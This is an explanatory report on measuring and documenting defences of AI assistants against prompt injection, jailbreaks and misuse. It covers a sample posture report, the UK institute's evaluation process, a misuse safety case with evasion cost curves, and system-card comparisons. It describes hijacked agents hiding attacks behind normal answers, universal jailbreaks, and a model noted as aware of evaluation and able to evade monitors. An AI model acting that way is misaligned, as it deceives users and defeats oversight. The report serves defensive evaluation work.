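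The response plan shouldn't rely on users to notice attacks, because a hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's instruction and then give its user a normal-looking answer. The plan needs another source of alerts, such as a log of outgoing messages that someone checks.

### A short report on the office assistant

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Office assistant, model release of 1 October 2026, filter version 1.3, tools for email and files; tested 2–20 November 2026 |
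| Claim | An outsider who knows how the filter works, sees only outputs and has one attempt per goal achieves at most 5% of injection goals |
| Defences and owners | Input filter (security team); limits on tools (platform team); safety training (model supplier) |
| Attack budget | Up to 200 practice queries per goal on a separate copy, with a fresh search for each arm, then one counted attempt |
| Injection | 4 of 100 goals with the filter (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%), 40 without |
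| Jailbreaks (worst type) | 10 of 100 with the filter (5.5% to 17.4%), 20 without |
| Data extraction | 2 of 100 with the filter (0.6% to 7.0%), 2 without; too few successes to measure an effect |
| Judge | Program checks for messages and leaked files; two people read all 200 jailbreak answers |
| Costs to users | 148 of 200 harmless tasks completed with the filter, 160 without |
| Known weaknesses | Four injections still work; details in the restricted version |
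| Untested | Disruption of service, poisoning, model extraction, and emails that borrow a jailbreak's wording |
| Residual risk | About 10 malicious emails expected in a three-month trial, so 0.4 successes on average, or 1.0 at the top of the interval; accepted by the head of operations for the trial only |
| Response plan | Security team reviews outgoing messages to new recipients daily and can disable sending within ten minutes |
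| Retest | New model release; change to the filter, prompt, tools or permissions; confirmed attack in use; published attack on a similar filter; end of trial |

The company's marketing team might summarise this as:

> Our filter stops 90% of attacks and keeps prompt injection below 5%.

The 90% is the relative reduction for injection alone, since the filter stopped half of the jailbreaks and had no measurable effect on extraction. The measured injection rate was below 5%, but the interval extends to almost 10%, so the test didn't establish that the true rate is. An accurate version would be:

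> In November 2026, testers who knew how the filter works achieved 4 of 100 prompt injection goals with the filter on and 40 with it off. The true success rate with the filter on could be above our 5% limit. The filter halved successful jailbreaks, but we could not measure its effect on data extraction.

The correction is longer and less impressive, but a customer can act on it. The uncertainty about the 5% limit is also why the head of operations approved only a trial.

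### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) describes a process for producing much of this evidence. It concerns misuse, in which users try to get harmful help from a model, but most of it also applies to prompt injection.

1. **State the requirements.** Developers turn a policy such as "users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent this. They also name the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions.
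2. **Write a safeguards plan.** It covers three kinds of protection: system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which keep attackers out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, static tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
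4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that are adequate at launch can fail later because people discover new jailbreaks.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification and shares it with outside reviewers. The institute also sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The second step would expose a gap in the office assistant's report. The assistant's filter is a system safeguard and its retest rules begin to cover maintenance, but there is no access safeguard against injection, because anyone can email the user. Protection against injection therefore depends entirely on the filter and the limits on tools. The company does have an access safeguard against jailbreaks, because it can suspend an employee's account.

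The AI Security Institute also publishes a template with specific questions for developers, which its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* says is meant to be lightweight. The fifth step of the institute's process is the hardest to standardise, because the process doesn't specify how low a success rate must be. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the remaining problem and gives an example of how a developer might connect test results to a limit on risk.

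### Measuring the effort of evading safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and payments for reported jailbreaks.

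The evaluation starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what an attacker would need. Red-team members then try to get answers to as many as possible. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from an unprotected model). For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a safeguard evasion cost curve.

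A curve contains more information than an attack success rate (ASR). Two testers might both fulfil 50 requests in 100 hours, one by spending two hours on each request and the other by spending 98 hours on a universal jailbreak and then using it to get all the answers in the last two. The second result is more worrying, because anyone who obtains that jailbreak can skip the 98 hours.

Account bans would make the testing slow and erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account, lets them keep working and adds time to their total. The developer bases the added time on how long a separate team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods than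 anyone tested.

### Turning effort into risk

The developer next needs to know whether that much effort would deter real attackers. Clymer and colleagues answer this with an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. For each situation, the expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist, so the integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The uplift is the difference between the harm with the protected assistant and the harm with no assistant:

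U = R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

(The published formula for the case without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the model by slowing attackers down. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

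In other words, an attacker who gets the same r answers has the same chance of success, but reaches that point later.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year. In 80% of them the attacker gives up after 20 days, and in the other 20% after 80 days. With an unprotected assistant, a novice gets five answers a day, or one every 0.2 days. If the red team's curves show that evading the safeguards adds 0.6 days per answer, each answer takes 0.8 days and the whole attempt takes four times as long. An attacker then makes only as much progress in 80 days with the protected assistant as in 20 days with the unprotected one.

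| | Chance of success after 20 days | After 80 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Unprotected assistant | 5% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Protected assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.18 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.72 successful attempts a year, and the protected one adds 0.10. If the developer had set a limit of 0.15, it could release the assistant only with the safeguards. But this depends on the guess about persistence. If half of the attackers were willing to spend 80 days, the protected assistant would add 0.175, which is over the limit.

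### The argument and its nested claims

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- **C1:** The assistant can only raise the risk in one way, by helping novices along a particular route to harm.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that route stays below T.
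- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

Most of the argument depends on C2, which is supported by further claims. One is that the developer will fix problems within a month. Another is that the evaluation errs on the side of overestimating risk. This requires representative requests, testers more capable than the average novice, test safeguards no stronger than the real ones, and a model that behaves in tests as it does in use. This structure lets a reviewer who rejects one claim see which others are no longer supported.

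The one-month promise is part of a set of three policies, under which the developer evaluates the assistant before release, continues to attack it afterwards, and improves the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes the threshold T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because attackers needed time to use the answers. In the worked example, such a jailbreak would eventually raise the uplift from 0.10 to 0.72.

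### Assumptions that could break the safety case

Clymer and colleagues say that some assumptions of their model are false but that a developer can make them all conservative. One assumption is that novices send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. A real attacker might skip the requests that the filters catch and find those answers in a library, which would make the safeguards less of an obstacle than E(r) implies. Another assumption is that attempts are independent, but when someone shares a working jailbreak, many attackers benefit at once.

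The method also works only when causing harm takes many requests and a long time. A response that takes a month is too late if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause the damage in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The method therefore cannot be applied directly to prompt injection in the office assistant, where one malicious email can leak a file. The assistant's developers are better off multiplying the expected number of emails by the success rate and the damage, as in their residual-risk entry.

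The safety case's claim that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing rests partly on research from 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests. It also found that the model could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Neither finding shows that Astra hides its weakness to jailbreaks, but a developer writing this safety case today would need newer evidence that models behave the same in tests as in use.

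A broader objection is that much of the argument rests on expert judgement. Experts choose the requests, estimate how many attackers there are and how long they persist, and vouch for the assumptions. Only the evasion times come directly from the safeguard test. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but maintain that it is generally more helpful than no model. Changing the inputs at least shows which guesses matter, as changing persistence did above. But a developer should report the range of results from plausible inputs, because a single figure would look far more certain than it is. Making every guess pessimistic isn't a full solution, since the model would then raise false alarms and developers would restrict systems needlessly.

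### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI developers' system cards are the nearest public equivalent to posture reports. The September 2026 cards for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 report attacks differently.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Mainly earlier models | Earlier models, and in several tests the same model with and without safeguards |
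| Jailbreak or injection attempts | Jailbreak results by attack budget; outside injection test at 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Outside injection test at 1, 10 and 15 attempts; other injection tests with up to 200 |
| Adaptive attacks | Multi-turn jailbreaks; automated email attacks on dots | Automated injection attacks on coding, browser and computer use |
| Outside tester | Gray Swan, for injection | Gray Swan, for injection |

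OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters that protect it in ChatGPT. One test uses a fixed set of prompts from attackers built to break earlier GPT models, so the older models' low scores on it are weak evidence of general progress. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. In the multi-turn test, the attackers adapt to the model's answers, and with a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. These results are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a jailbreak would succeed against ChatGPT.

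The August update for GPT-5.6 calls its multi-turn jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". OpenAI explains that with a large budget, both the grader and the model have to be right every time.

Readers of Anthropic's system cards can often work out how much a safeguard contributes. Superalign summarises the results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent that operates a computer. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14, the apparent benefit of 21 points comes from only three scenarios, which would have been obvious if the counts had been published.

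For prompt injection, OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. In one comparison against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The company reports the share of attacks that each defending model resisted, so higher is better:

| Model | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted | Indirect injections that succeeded |
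|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 4.20% |

OpenAI published the figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in its October 7 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). They are taken here from an article by the financial journalist 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"). The GPT-5.6 Sol figure for direct attacks comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

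Scores close to 100% make large differences in attack success rates look small. GPT-6 Sol and Astra are less than three points apart on indirect injections, but attacks succeeded nearly 14 times as often against Sol. The smaller model, Luna, may have become less secure. TechRepublic reports that attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.20% against GPT-6 Luna. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards generally aren't directly comparable, so the increase is a reason to ask OpenAI for a side-by-side test, not proof that security declined.

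OpenAI also trained Astra to resist GPT-Red's attacks, so testing Astra with GPT-Red makes it look more secure than it is. Gray Swan, an outside tester, used 1,810 attacks from public contests, with Astra's safeguards on, and estimated that attacks would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success from the GPT-Red test, 15 independent attempts would succeed at most 3.1% of the time. The scenarios differ, but the gap suggests that Astra is less secure against unfamiliar attacks than against those resembling its training.

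Fable 5.1's result of 1.0% at 15 attempts also comes from a Gray Swan benchmark, but it can't be ranked against Astra's 8.5% because the attacks, configurations and rules for excluding models may differ.

The tests of dots come closest to what a posture report needs, because they cover a complete product. OpenAI sent dots 100 batches of 500 emails. Each batch included 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The attacker knew the agent's tools and its rules on confirmation. If each batch counts as one trial, the true share of batches containing a successful attack could still be as high as 3%. A second test refined one email at a time over 100 searches, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

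### When to test again

Results for fast-changing products go out of date quickly. In 2026, OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card in July, an update for ChatGPT in August, the Astra card in September and an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, eleven weeks after the Astra card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer using the July report in December would be relying on tests of models that OpenAI had since replaced in much of its product range.

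A full evaluation after every change would be too expensive for most teams. They can rerun saved attacks each time, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and reserve new adaptive attacks for larger changes. A new model, a new tool or wider permissions should always count as a large change, because each can create routes that the old attacks don't cover. When someone reports a new attack, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a fix and tests again. The retest should include variations on the attack, since a fix may only block the reported wording.

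Some tests also need replacing. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on OpenAI's test of known injections in connected apps, as GPT-5.5 Instant had. By September, OpenAI had retired the test as saturated.

Reports need corrections as well as retests. The OpenAI card for Astra has a dated change log. One entry corrects health scores from a misconfigured test, and another adds a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Without the log, readers of the first version wouldn't know that anything had changed.

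### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The technical file must include dated and signed test reports.

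An ordinary office assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, but the company that supplies its model may have its own duties. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice. Under its safety and security chapter, they write a report on each such model and keep it up to date. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable and describes the evaluations and safeguards.

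In the United States, one measure in NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is for organisations to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but it doesn't prescribe metrics. A report with the fields above would supply much of the security evidence for all of these documents. Meeting a documentation rule doesn't show that a defence works, though, because a provider could truthfully document a weak static test.

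### What to publish and what to hold back

A posture report helps customers and researchers for some of the same reasons it helps attackers. For example, customers can use the list of untested attacks to see what to worry about, but attackers can also use it to decide what to try first.

If a defence should withstand attackers who know its design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, withholding the design achieves little. There is more reason to withhold working attacks, because in the uplift model safeguards reduce risk only by slowing attackers down, and a published universal jailbreak would remove most of that delay for everyone at once. Success rates are the safest detail to publish, since knowing that 4% of attacks work doesn't reveal which ones.

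Developers can write one full report and derive less detailed versions from it:

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Claim, threat model, configuration, counts, intervals, costs, types of attack tested and omitted, unresolved weaknesses in general terms |
| Restricted | Customers, regulators and outside reviewers under an agreement | Also the judge's instructions, results for each goal, filter thresholds and descriptions of successful attacks |
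| Internal | The people who maintain the defences | Also the working attacks, logs and fixes in progress |

OpenAI already does something like this. Its published account of the safeguards for dots summarises an internal report. The company's leaders used the full report when deciding to launch, and it contains further details that could help attackers. The AI Security Institute likewise accepts that developers needn't share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone.

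A company could withhold embarrassing results by claiming that they are dangerous to publish. To prevent this, the public version should mark and explain each omission, and it should never leave out an attack type because the defence did badly against it. An outside reviewer with the full report can then confirm that the public figures match it. Most details should also be withheld only for a limited time. Once the office assistant's developers have blocked the four injections that still work and checked the fixes, they can publish descriptions so that other teams can test their own filters against the same techniques.
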